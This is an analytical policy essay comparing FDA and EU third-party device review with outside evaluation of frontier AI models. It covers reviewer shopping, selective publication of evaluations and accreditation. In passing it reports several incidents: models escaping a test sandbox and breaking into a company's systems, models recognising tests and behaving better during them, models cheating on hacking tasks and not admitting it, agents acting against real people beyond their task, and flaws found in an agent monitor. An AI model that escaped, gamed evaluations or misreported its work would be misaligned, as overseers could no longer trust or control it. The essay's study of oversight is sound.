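On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the 2017 system. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation had concluded that the current rules caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The Commission expects its changes to save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025).

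The proposal would reduce the role of notified bodies, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules* (2025). Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that certificates would no longer need renewal every five years and that some devices would move to a lower risk class. Reed Smith's *EU proposes to simplify medical devices rules* describes a separate draft regulation that would set common timelines and price-quotation rules for notified bodies.

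| | Before the PIP scandal | 2017 regulation | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unannounced audits** | At the notified body's discretion | At least once every five years | Largely abolished, according to TÜV-Verband |
| **Life of a certificate** | Up to five years | Up to five years | No fixed limit |
| **Role of notified bodies** | Narrower than now | Wider | Reduced |

Device makers mostly like the plan. MedTech Europe (2026), their trade association, supports open-ended certificates and says patients would stay as safe as before. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU lawmaking, welcomed the proposal by 191 votes to none.

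In an open letter to EU lawmakers, the notified bodies warned that the plan would largely end surprise inspections of production and lower the requirements for high-risk devices. Joachim Bühler, who runs their German association, said that people would often notice a fault only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. The association has a financial interest, and it says in its own statement that the reform endangers the bodies' economic basis. TÜV Rheinland, one of its members, spent years in court denying that it had a duty to make surprise visits to PIP.

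Bühler's point is still a good one. If notified bodies make surprise visits only when they already suspect something, their duty will again be close to the one the Court of Justice described in Schmitt's case, under which PIP escaped notice for years. Dropping the five-year renewal looks less risky, because renewal takes up reviewers' time whether or not the device has changed. To shorten the queue, the EU could drop renewals and keep the surprise visits.

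The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on December 3, 2026, according to *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* in the German pharmacy journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung. The committee kept most of the Commission's proposal and made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

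Notified bodies will need better information to decide which manufacturers to watch. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for them to have access to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, so that they can match their oversight to the risk. The FDA's outside reviewers also lack access to the agency's confidential files, but an FDA official can look at those files before making the decision.

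## Reviewer shopping

Reviewer shopping means choosing or changing reviewers to find the one most likely to approve. The FDA calls it forum shopping and has had rules against it since 1998. No case appears to have been publicly documented in its third-party program, either because the program offers little to shop for or because the FDA would rarely hear about it. In Europe, undercover journalists found in 2012 that some private bodies and their agents were openly selling leniency. AI developers can shop even more easily by commissioning several private evaluations and publishing the mildest one.

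### Three ways to shop

A manufacturer can submit the same file to several reviewers until one recommends approval. It can move to a private reviewer after the agency has objected. It can also use only a reviewer it knows to be lenient and therefore never receive a refusal.

A change of reviewer isn't always shopping. The first reviewer may lack the right specialist, take too long or make a mistake. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets depend on companies being free to leave an inefficient regulator. But a strict reviewer asks more questions and so tends to be slower, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company left because of the delay or the questions.

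### How much a manufacturer gains

Suppose a surgical mask leaks, and a reviewer working from the file has a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing it. If three reviewers err independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. A manufacturer that tries all three therefore has about a 27 percent chance of getting at least one pass, even though each reviewer's error rate is still 10 percent.

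In practice, reviewers' mistakes overlap, because they read the same file, follow the same guidance and attend the same FDA training. Suppose that for 5 in every 100 bad masks, no reviewer could detect the fault from the file, perhaps because a laboratory copied the test results. To keep the average error at 10 percent, each reviewer must wrongly pass about 5.3 percent of the other 95. The chance that at least one of three reviewers passes a bad mask is then 0.05 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.947³), or about 19 percent. If reviewers shared all their mistakes, the chance would stay at 10 percent however many of them reviewed the file.

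| Reviewers tried | Chance of a pass, independent mistakes | Half of mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, manufacturers gain less from shopping among them, but patients are still not protected, because a mask with a fault that no reviewer can see will pass on the first attempt.

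A register of every attempt can remove the gain from reviewer shopping. If a refusal stands until the manufacturer fixes the fault or wins an appeal, the chance of a wrong pass stays at 10 percent no matter how many reviewers the manufacturer approaches.

Even without that rule, the agency could use a register to judge how reliable a pass is. Suppose one mask in ten is bad, and each reviewer independently passes 90 percent of good masks and 10 percent of bad ones. A mask that passes on its first attempt has only about a 1 percent chance of being bad. A mask that passes after two refusals has a 50 percent chance, but someone who sees only the final recommendation can't distinguish the two cases.

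Manufacturers that consistently choose a lenient reviewer are harder to deal with. Suppose three reviewers wrongly pass 2, 8 and 20 percent of bad masks, which still averages 10 percent. A manufacturer that knows this can go straight to the third reviewer and double its chance of getting a bad mask passed, from 10 to 20 percent, in a single attempt. The register would show only that one reviewer received the file and passed it.

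### The FDA's defenses

The FDA set out its main rule on shopping in *Medical Devices; Implementation of Third Party Review* (1998), six months before the permanent program opened. Reviewers had to adopt policies for identifying, preventing and reporting shopping, and make sure that a manufacturer hadn't already presented the same file to another reviewer. If the FDA finds that two reviewers have reviewed the same 510(k), it presumes that the manufacturer was shopping. It may then refuse the file "special processing", presumably including the 30-day decision, unless the manufacturer has a good explanation.

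This puts much of the burden on the new reviewer, which profits from the switch. It is supposed to check whether the manufacturer was shopping and, if so, report it. It can't easily ask the previous reviewer, because the law forbids reviewers to disclose a manufacturer's confidential information without written consent, so in practice it has to rely heavily on what the manufacturer says. If the first reviewer warns that it will recommend NSE and the manufacturer withdraws its file, the FDA may never learn that the first review happened.

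The FDA can much more easily stop a manufacturer from moving to a private reviewer after the FDA itself has objected, because it has its own records. Under its 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can't use the third-party route for a device if its earlier 510(k) for that device ended in anything other than a finding of substantial equivalence. This rules out manufacturers that withdrew their submissions after hearing the FDA's concerns, as well as those that received a finding of not substantially equivalent. If the rule didn't cover withdrawals, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw and start again with a private reviewer.

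The legal basis for this bar is somewhat unclear. The guidance cites a clause of section 523, but according to the U.S. Code, that clause directs the FDA to publish a list of the device types that outsiders may review and doesn't mention a company's earlier failure. The FDA may have other grounds for the bar, but a manufacturer could argue that the cited clause doesn't authorize it. The bar applies to "that submitter", so it might not cover a second company that had bought the design.

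The guidance has several other protections:

- The FDA reviews only one submission for a device at a time, so a manufacturer can't have a direct file and a third-party file running together.
- Reviewers should ask manufacturers to disclose all earlier contacts with the FDA about the device, including informal feedback and failed applications.
- The manufacturer should sign a letter that lists its related submissions and lets the FDA discuss them with the reviewer.
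- Reviewers should check that a manufacturer hasn't changed its description of the device, or its intended use, to get a different FDA office to review it.

A manufacturer can also shop for reviewers inside a public agency. Refusal rates differ between the FDA's offices, so a manufacturer could gain from describing a borderline product in a way that sends it to the office that refuses less often.

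### Why no American case is known

No case of reviewer shopping has been documented, but this is weak evidence that manufacturers don't shop. If a manufacturer tried two reviewers and only the second forwarded the file, the FDA's public performance reports would not show the first attempt. Reviewers' unbroken run of SE recommendations is consistent with both no shopping and manufacturers quietly taking weak files elsewhere.

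The better reason to doubt that shopping is common is that manufacturers have few reviewers to choose from. According to the FDA, Regulatory Technology Services handled 41 of the 67 submissions accepted in fiscal 2025, and Third Party Review Group handled 24. The other five organizations handled two between them. The same two firms handled 75 of 77 submissions in fiscal 2023 and 64 of 68 in fiscal 2024.

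A manufacturer that fails with one of the leading firms has one other experienced firm to try. In the example above, a second attempt raises the chance of a wrong pass from 10 percent to at most 19 percent. The manufacturer could also try one of the nearly idle organizations, but under the FDA's 2018 plan, the agency re-reviews everything from a new individual reviewer. The FDA still makes its own decision after any reviewer passes a device.

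Public data also give little help to a manufacturer looking for a lenient reviewer. Both firms recommended SE for every finished file, so their recommendations can't show which is more lenient. The FDA's holds on their files are slightly more informative, since a lenient reviewer should leave the agency with more questions. By the end of September 2025, the FDA had issued 20 holds on 63 finished files from Third Party Review Group and 27 on 125 from Regulatory Technology Services, or 0.32 and 0.22 per file, but this difference could easily be chance. Third Party Review Group's share of accepted files also rose from 27 percent in fiscal 2023 to 36 percent in 2025, as we'd expect if manufacturers wanted leniency. However, it had only three more accepted files in 2025 than in 2023, while its competitor had 13 fewer.

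A market this small leaves less room for reviewer shopping, but it makes the program depend on two firms. If either closed, the FDA could still offer manufacturers the names of two reviewers, as the law requires, but perhaps not two with recent experience. Withdrawing accreditation from Regulatory Technology Services would remove the firm that handled 61 percent of the files. The FDA took almost 17 months to withdraw one reviewer's accreditation even with written proof of forgery, and it might hesitate longer over a firm that the program can't easily do without.

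Even with only two firms, reviewers still face pressure to be lenient, because a manufacturer needs only one alternative to credibly threaten to leave.

### The fictitious hip implant

European manufacturers had far more choice. In 2012 they could pick from more than 70 notified bodies across the EU, and a certificate from any one of them let them sell throughout the EU without an official having to confirm the decision. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*, a review of the EU rules, also notes that these bodies differed in how closely they scrutinized devices. In the table above, a bad product had a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

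That year the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how notified bodies would treat a bad product. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, a group of experts wrote a file for a fictional hip replacement based on a banned implant that had reportedly caused problems in thousands of patients. Reporters posing as a Chinese device company then looked for someone to certify it.

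Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the device provisional approval. One representative told the reporters that he was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and one body's fee depended on whether the product passed. Two bodies in Turkey, which can also issue the CE mark, offered to loosen requirements to speed up the process, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

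The reporters also searched in Seoul. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a sales pitch there by ITC in Asia, a company that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. It claimed more than 1,000 clients and offered, in effect, to guarantee the hip access to the European market. "We only focus on how to help our clients," one employee said. A manufacturer in Europe could apparently buy something close to guaranteed clearance, which the FDA tells its reviewers not to promise or advertise.

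The accused organizations disputed the story. ITC said it had complied with the law. SGS, a large testing company, said it would have found the problem in its later technical review and denied the hip a CE mark. Nobody can check this, because the implant was imaginary and no notified body issued a final certificate. The investigation shows that a manufacturer with an obviously dangerous design could find several organizations eager for its business, and that some of them treated leniency as a selling point. It doesn't show how many notified bodies were lenient, because the reporters were looking for ones that were.

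There was also some evidence that real manufacturers shopped for reviewers. A committee of British MPs reported in November 2012 that manufacturers were seeking approval in the countries with the least stringent regimes, according to UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012). The engineering institution IMechE reported that some went to a second notified body after a refusal and passed, but the committee couldn't say how often this happened. Andrew Miller, the committee's chair, told the House of Commons that the law treated an earlier refusal as commercially confidential, according to Hansard's *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013). The second notified body might therefore know nothing about the first one's objections.

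The MPs wanted a public record of every approach a manufacturer made to any notified body. The European Commission proposed forbidding manufacturers to apply to more than one at a time. Miller suggested that the health service also require anyone bidding to supply a device to disclose the device's full regulatory history, including failures. That would have worked without a change in EU law, and a refusal would have hurt the manufacturer's bid even after another body had approved the device.

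The EU's 2017 regulation adopted a version of these ideas. A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must tell a new one about earlier refusals and withdrawals. A notified body must also inform the others when a manufacturer withdraws before a decision. This goes further than the American rules, because the information comes from the notified body as well as the manufacturer. Sharing this information also matters more in Europe, because notified bodies still far outnumber the FDA's reviewers.

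### Choosing which AI evaluation to publish

An AI developer in the US doesn't need an evaluator's approval to release a model, but it may want a favorable report to show to customers, investors or a court. It can commission three evaluations and publish only the mildest report, even if the other two are worrying. If each evaluator has an independent 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, the developer has a 27 percent chance of getting at least one clean report to publish.

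A developer can get a milder report without finding a more lenient evaluator, because it usually sets the conditions of the evaluation. The result of an AI evaluation depends heavily on how long the evaluator has, what tools it can use, and whether it can test a version of the model without the usual safeguards. An evaluator with three days and restricted access will probably find less than an equally careful one with four weeks and full access.

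The closest documented case concerns performance, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to get a flattering one, partly because some versions will score well by chance. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the paper. Testing several versions is a normal part of development, and the problem is publishing the best score without the number of attempts.

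California's new laws let a developer keep an evaluator's findings private, so they don't prevent selective publication. In a lawsuit, the developer could offer its most favorable audit as evidence. The other side could ask for the other audits before trial, but the developer might argue that those its lawyers had commissioned were privileged.

New York's bill would do better, because the verifier itself would have to publish a summary. Developers could still commission private trial assessments first, or perhaps end an assessment early if it was going badly.

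Forcing developers to publish every evaluation would be a mistake, though. Private testing lets a developer find and fix faults before release, as Anthropic said it did after Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4. If early tests always brought bad publicity, developers would probably commission fewer of them.

A register could avoid this by recording that an evaluation took place without publishing all its contents. Before work began, the evaluator would log its name, the model version, the questions it planned to answer and the access it would have. Afterward it would log its conclusion, or the reason it stopped. A public agency would see the whole record, and the public would at least see how many evaluations the developer had commissioned for the released model. A developer that fixed a fault could point to the later evaluation that confirmed the fix.

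Medicine offers good evidence that such records matter. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with all 74 trials registered with the FDA. In the journals, 94 percent of the trials appeared positive, but the FDA's analysis found that only 51 percent of the registered trials were. The researchers could measure this gap because the companies had to tell the FDA about trials they never published.

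A register would still miss a developer that hired a lenient evaluator from the start and stayed with it. An agency could identify lenient evaluators by giving several evaluators the same access to a model with a weakness the agency already knew about, then checking which of them reported it.

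## How far the device evidence applies to AI models

The FDA estimates that about half of the 510(k) submissions it receives are eligible for third-party review. It reviews riskier, newer and more complicated devices itself, so the track record of outside reviewers comes from devices the agency had already judged suitable for them. A frontier model assessed on whether it helps users with weapons or cyberattacks would meet none of the FDA's criteria for outside review. A consumer chatbot assessed for child safety would fit them somewhat better, mainly if the evaluator had a narrow question to answer.

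### The FDA's tests, applied to two AI products

Risk comes first. By law, class III devices are ineligible, and a reviewer that wants to handle permanent implants or life-sustaining devices must explain in detail how this would benefit public health. The FDA also weighs four other factors for each type of device:

- **Familiarity.** New technology may rule a device out.
- **Information.** If a reviewer would need facts that the FDA can't share, such as another company's secrets, the agency may keep the work.
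- **Expertise.** Computational modeling or complicated clinical data usually call for several kinds of specialist. Sample images and tests on stored specimens usually don't.
- **Safety alarms.** The FDA removed duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine, because of a safety problem with cleaning them between patients.

The FDA weighs these factors together and doesn't score them, so the verdicts in this table are judgments.

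| FDA test | Frontier model: help with weapons or cyberattacks | Consumer chatbot: child safety |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate risk | Fails. The worst case is mass death | Mixed. Crude language is minor, but encouraging suicide isn't |
| Well-understood product | Fails. A new release may have new abilities | Mixed. The obvious harms are familiar, but the effects of years of use aren't |
| Information outsiders can have | Fails. Much of it is secret | Mostly passes. A tester can pose as a child |
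| No need for many fields | Fails. It takes biologists, chemists, hackers and AI researchers | Mixed. Simple checks need few specialists |
| No current safety alarm | Fails | Fails |

Secrecy makes frontier models harder to review in two ways. Developers guard the details of their models, and governments can't share classified knowledge about weapons with most private firms. Without that knowledge, an evaluator may not recognize which of a model's answers would help a weapons program. Chatbots are easier to examine from outside, although *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns that researchers who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

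The safety alarms about AI models are recent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models and had room to improve on child safety.

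FDA staff review a device that fails these tests, but no US agency has a duty to review a frontier model that fails them, because none has to approve the model before release. A capable agency can therefore use the tests to decide when to do reviews itself, but the tests can't show that private evaluation is worse than no evaluation.

The FDA can also admit part of a device type to third-party review and exclude the rest, and a similar split would help with chatbots. An evaluator could open accounts registered to 13-year-olds and send 500 scripted requests for self-harm instructions. Psychologists could write the requests and scoring rules once, and anyone could repeat the test. This is fairly close to the tests on stored specimens that the FDA lets outside reviewers judge. Determining whether three years of daily conversation harms a lonely teenager would be much harder and would require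 long-term data on real children.

### Predicates, standards and a fixed product

A 510(k) reviewer can compare a new mask with a predicate that the FDA already accepts. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is its predecessor. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and Mythos 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives November 9 as the release date of Mythos 5.2. An evaluator could ask whether Mythos 5.2 is as safe as Mythos 5.1.

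But no public authority ever found Mythos 5.1 safe, so equivalence to it would prove little. Developers also release new models mainly because the models can do more, and new abilities can add danger in a way that better filtering in a mask does not. For example, a model that writes better software may also write better malware. A strict equivalence test would therefore stop most major releases, and a loose one would let danger build up in small steps. If each version could be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, ten versions would allow an increase of about 160 percent.

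Some drift is already visible in biology. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes trials in which people worked on difficult scientific problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological risk. But he asks what number would have crossed it, and he doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. A fixed limit would prevent drift only if someone set it before seeing the results.

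Nearly all AI medical devices reach the market through a 510(k), so they offer a partial test of how well predicates work for AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices with FDA recall records and found recalls for 60 of them. About 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and those that did not had a recall rate of about 1.6 percent a year over the next two. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

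Lee and colleagues suspect that 510(k) review overlooks early failures of AI. That seems plausible, because comparing a device's file with its predicate's doesn't show how the software will perform on a new hospital's patients. The FDA made the final decision on all of these devices, so the weakness probably lies more in the evidence it asked for than in who reviewed it.

Masks also have settled standards. A reviewer can compare a mask's measured filtration rate with a published requirement, but no similar number exists for a model's usefulness to a terrorist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how outsiders should test frontier models, what the tests should cover, or how anyone should act on the results. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models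 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), the code doesn't clarify what that means in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models for three years, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) aims only at best practice that might inform formal standards later.

Finally, a mask stays the same after review, and a manufacturer that changes it significantly needs a new 510(k). By contrast, Mythos 5 was the newest Mythos model for 84 days, and Mythos 5.1 for 69. Third-party device reviews average 128 days, so an evaluator that started on release day and worked at that pace would have finished each report after the next version came out.

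Even one version of a model can be several products. Anthropic offers the same model as Fable to everyone and as Mythos, with looser safeguards on biology and hacking, to approved users. It also dealt with most of the self-harm and child-safety problems in its June model by editing its own app's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. That fix wouldn't automatically apply to another company's app built on the same model, and Anthropic could undo it with another edit. A parent would therefore learn little about a particular app from a certificate for the model, and even a certificate for the app could be out of date by the next day.

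*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sensibly concludes that an assessment's finding should apply only to a stated version, setting and use of a system. Developers would then have to buy assessments far more often than they do now. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

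### What outside evaluators achieved in 2026

Most outside evaluators test a frontier model through an API, an interface for sending it prompts and receiving its replies. METR's tests of Anthropic's models are an example of what evaluators can do with this access. Those tests mainly examined whether a model could automate AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about testing for weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

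Before the June release, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did well enough that METR couldn't use the results to set an upper limit on its abilities. Relying partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

METR (2026) had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR (2026) also had ten business days to test Opus 5.5. It used five tasks and stated that it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. This work resembles a file review with a few spot tests, and METR has less power than a 510(k) reviewer to demand missing evidence.

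In September, METR (2026) recorded its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, 47 days before the release. It found the model substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Anthropic didn't pay for the three latest tests, but it could review and edit each summary before METR approved it.

Evaluators learned different things when they worked inside the companies, as Charnock and colleagues describe. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

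These visits resemble factory inspections more than product reviews. They can catch weaknesses that prompting through an API would not reveal, such as a monitoring system that misses part of what agents do. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

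Giving a reviewer more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR much more internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic had a fair reason, since the details might have helped other developers move faster, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The 510(k) program handles this problem better because the FDA official who makes the decision can read the confidential file and challenge the reviewer without publishing anything.

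There is little public evidence that outside findings changed a release in 2026. Anthropic described METR's results on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from very low to low, but attributed the change to a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests, not to METR's findings. Apollo's 2025 warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 is a clearer case of an outside finding that mattered.

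Agreement between METR and Anthropic is as hard to interpret as agreement between 510(k) reviewers and the FDA. Anthropic may have judged its models correctly, or METR may have had too little time and access to find its mistakes. Anthropic declined to treat Mythos 5.2 as crossing one of its thresholds for automated research. Mowshowitz thinks it should have, and he reports that METR estimated in November that AI had made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

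### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a mask, an AI model may behave better in a test if it picks up signs that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that affect a real choice, in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior.

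If a model can recognize tests, an audit could understate its misbehavior by a little or a lot. Suppose an audit finds misbehavior in 1 percent of transcripts, and the model always behaves well when it recognizes a test and otherwise acts as it would in real use. If it recognizes 43 percent of the tests, the true rate is 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.8 percent. But scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave often look contrived. If it recognizes 95 percent of those, the same 1 percent finding implies a true rate in such situations of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 percent.

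Researchers can suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and watch whether its behavior changes. Anthropic ran such experiments on Mythos 5. An outside evaluator with only API access can't run them, so for this problem the type of access matters more than how many days it lasts.

Cheating can cause a different error, in which an evaluator who looks only at the final score mistakes a shortcut for skill. Someone therefore has to examine how the model got its result. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most did not admit it when asked.

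Volkswagen's diesel cars are probably the nearest precedent among ordinary products for AI models that recognize tests. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. Engineers built in the deception deliberately, whereas test awareness in AI models can emerge from training. In both cases, though, someone has to check how the product behaves in real use, which an evaluator hired to write a pre-release report usually doesn't do.

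### What the accrediting authority needs to know

The FDA can judge outside reviewers partly because it does the same work itself, on a far larger scale. Its staff know what makes a good review of a mask and can compare an outside review with their own.

California's Government Operations Agency has no comparable experience with AI models, and its job is harder because IVO applicants will propose their own methods. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators exist yet. They suggest borrowing from forensic science, where examiners can slip a case with a known answer into a laboratory's ordinary work. To do this for AI, someone would have to build a model with a weakness and keep that weakness secret. Building such a model takes much the same skill as finding the weakness.

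Government AI institutes could build the trial models, run secure facilities for dangerous tests, train state officials and repeat a sample of each evaluator's work. AISI is the obvious candidate, but its access to models depends on the goodwill of AI companies and the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the White House asked both companies in September to keep their new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

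The American counterpart is much weaker. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and that officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Some people hope being closer to the president will bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear politics will affect its findings.

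Two federal proposals would have CAISSI or the Commerce Department license evaluators. CAISSI's $10 million budget might cover the administrative work of licensing, since it is about six times what the FDA receives each year for its third-party program. But that program's staff can consult experts among the FDA's other device staff, and CAISSI has no similar group to draw on.

An accreditor also has to judge whether an evaluator can test safely, because a hacking test, unlike a review of a mask file, can attack a stranger's computer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the task AISI had set them. AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have the tools an attacker has. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened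 internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It had resumed most of its evaluation work by October 1. Since this happened at one of the best-funded public evaluators, a small private firm shouldn't get permission to run such tests based on its written procedures alone.

### Reasons to delegate anyway

Defenders of delegation can reply that if state officials know less about AI than METR does, they would probably be worse evaluators. The FDA can reserve difficult devices for its own experts, but California has no such experts to review frontier models. Using outside reviewers may be the best choice for now, even where the FDA would not allow it under its own tests.

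This is a good argument against having an unprepared agency evaluate models itself, but a weaker one against public oversight, because some of the most useful checks take little technical knowledge. An official can confirm that an evaluator's listed staff work there, compare the model version tested with the one on sale, and ask what the developer removed from the report.

Delegation also looks better where tests are cheap to repeat. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations with distressed teenagers, an evaluator would need about 30,000 simulated conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, because the chance of seeing none is 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 0.05. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. A conversation with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would cost 16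 cents, so the whole test would cost about $4,800, not including grading the replies.

At that price, an evaluator could repeat the test after every update, and an official could rerun part of it as a check. That largely answers the objection that AI products keep changing, at least for questions that can be scripted. Repeating the test would not reveal harms missing from the script, nor would it help if the model recognizes all 30,000 conversations as tests. Tests involving people are also much harder to repeat. The biology trials of Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in each of two scenarios and allowed 16 hours for the task, and no evaluator could organize that again for every small change.

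A state could begin with cheap, repeatable tests, as the FDA's pilot began with a limited list of devices. Kalkar and colleagues want each designation to cover a defined kind of work, so an evaluator approved for classroom AI tutors would need separate approval to assess hacking ability. They would require only what evaluators can already measure and add duties as methods improve. Connecticut could try this approach in the pilot it has enacted, which allows up to five IVOs. The main danger is that a company will advertise a narrow pass as proof that its product is safe, so a certificate for the scripted self-harm test should name only that test.

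The FDA also has a rule worth copying, which lets it take back a single submission if a change to an otherwise eligible device raises new concerns. An AI program could similarly require an evaluator to hand a model over to a government institute when the model's abilities exceed what the evaluator's tests can measure. Mythos 5 would have met that condition in June, when METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities using 38 tasks. According to The Decoder, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had already passed 16 hours, the point beyond which METR's measurements of task length become unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A program limited to well-measured risks could cover a good deal of child safety, but it would currently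 leave out many of the dangers lawmakers want frontier models assessed for.
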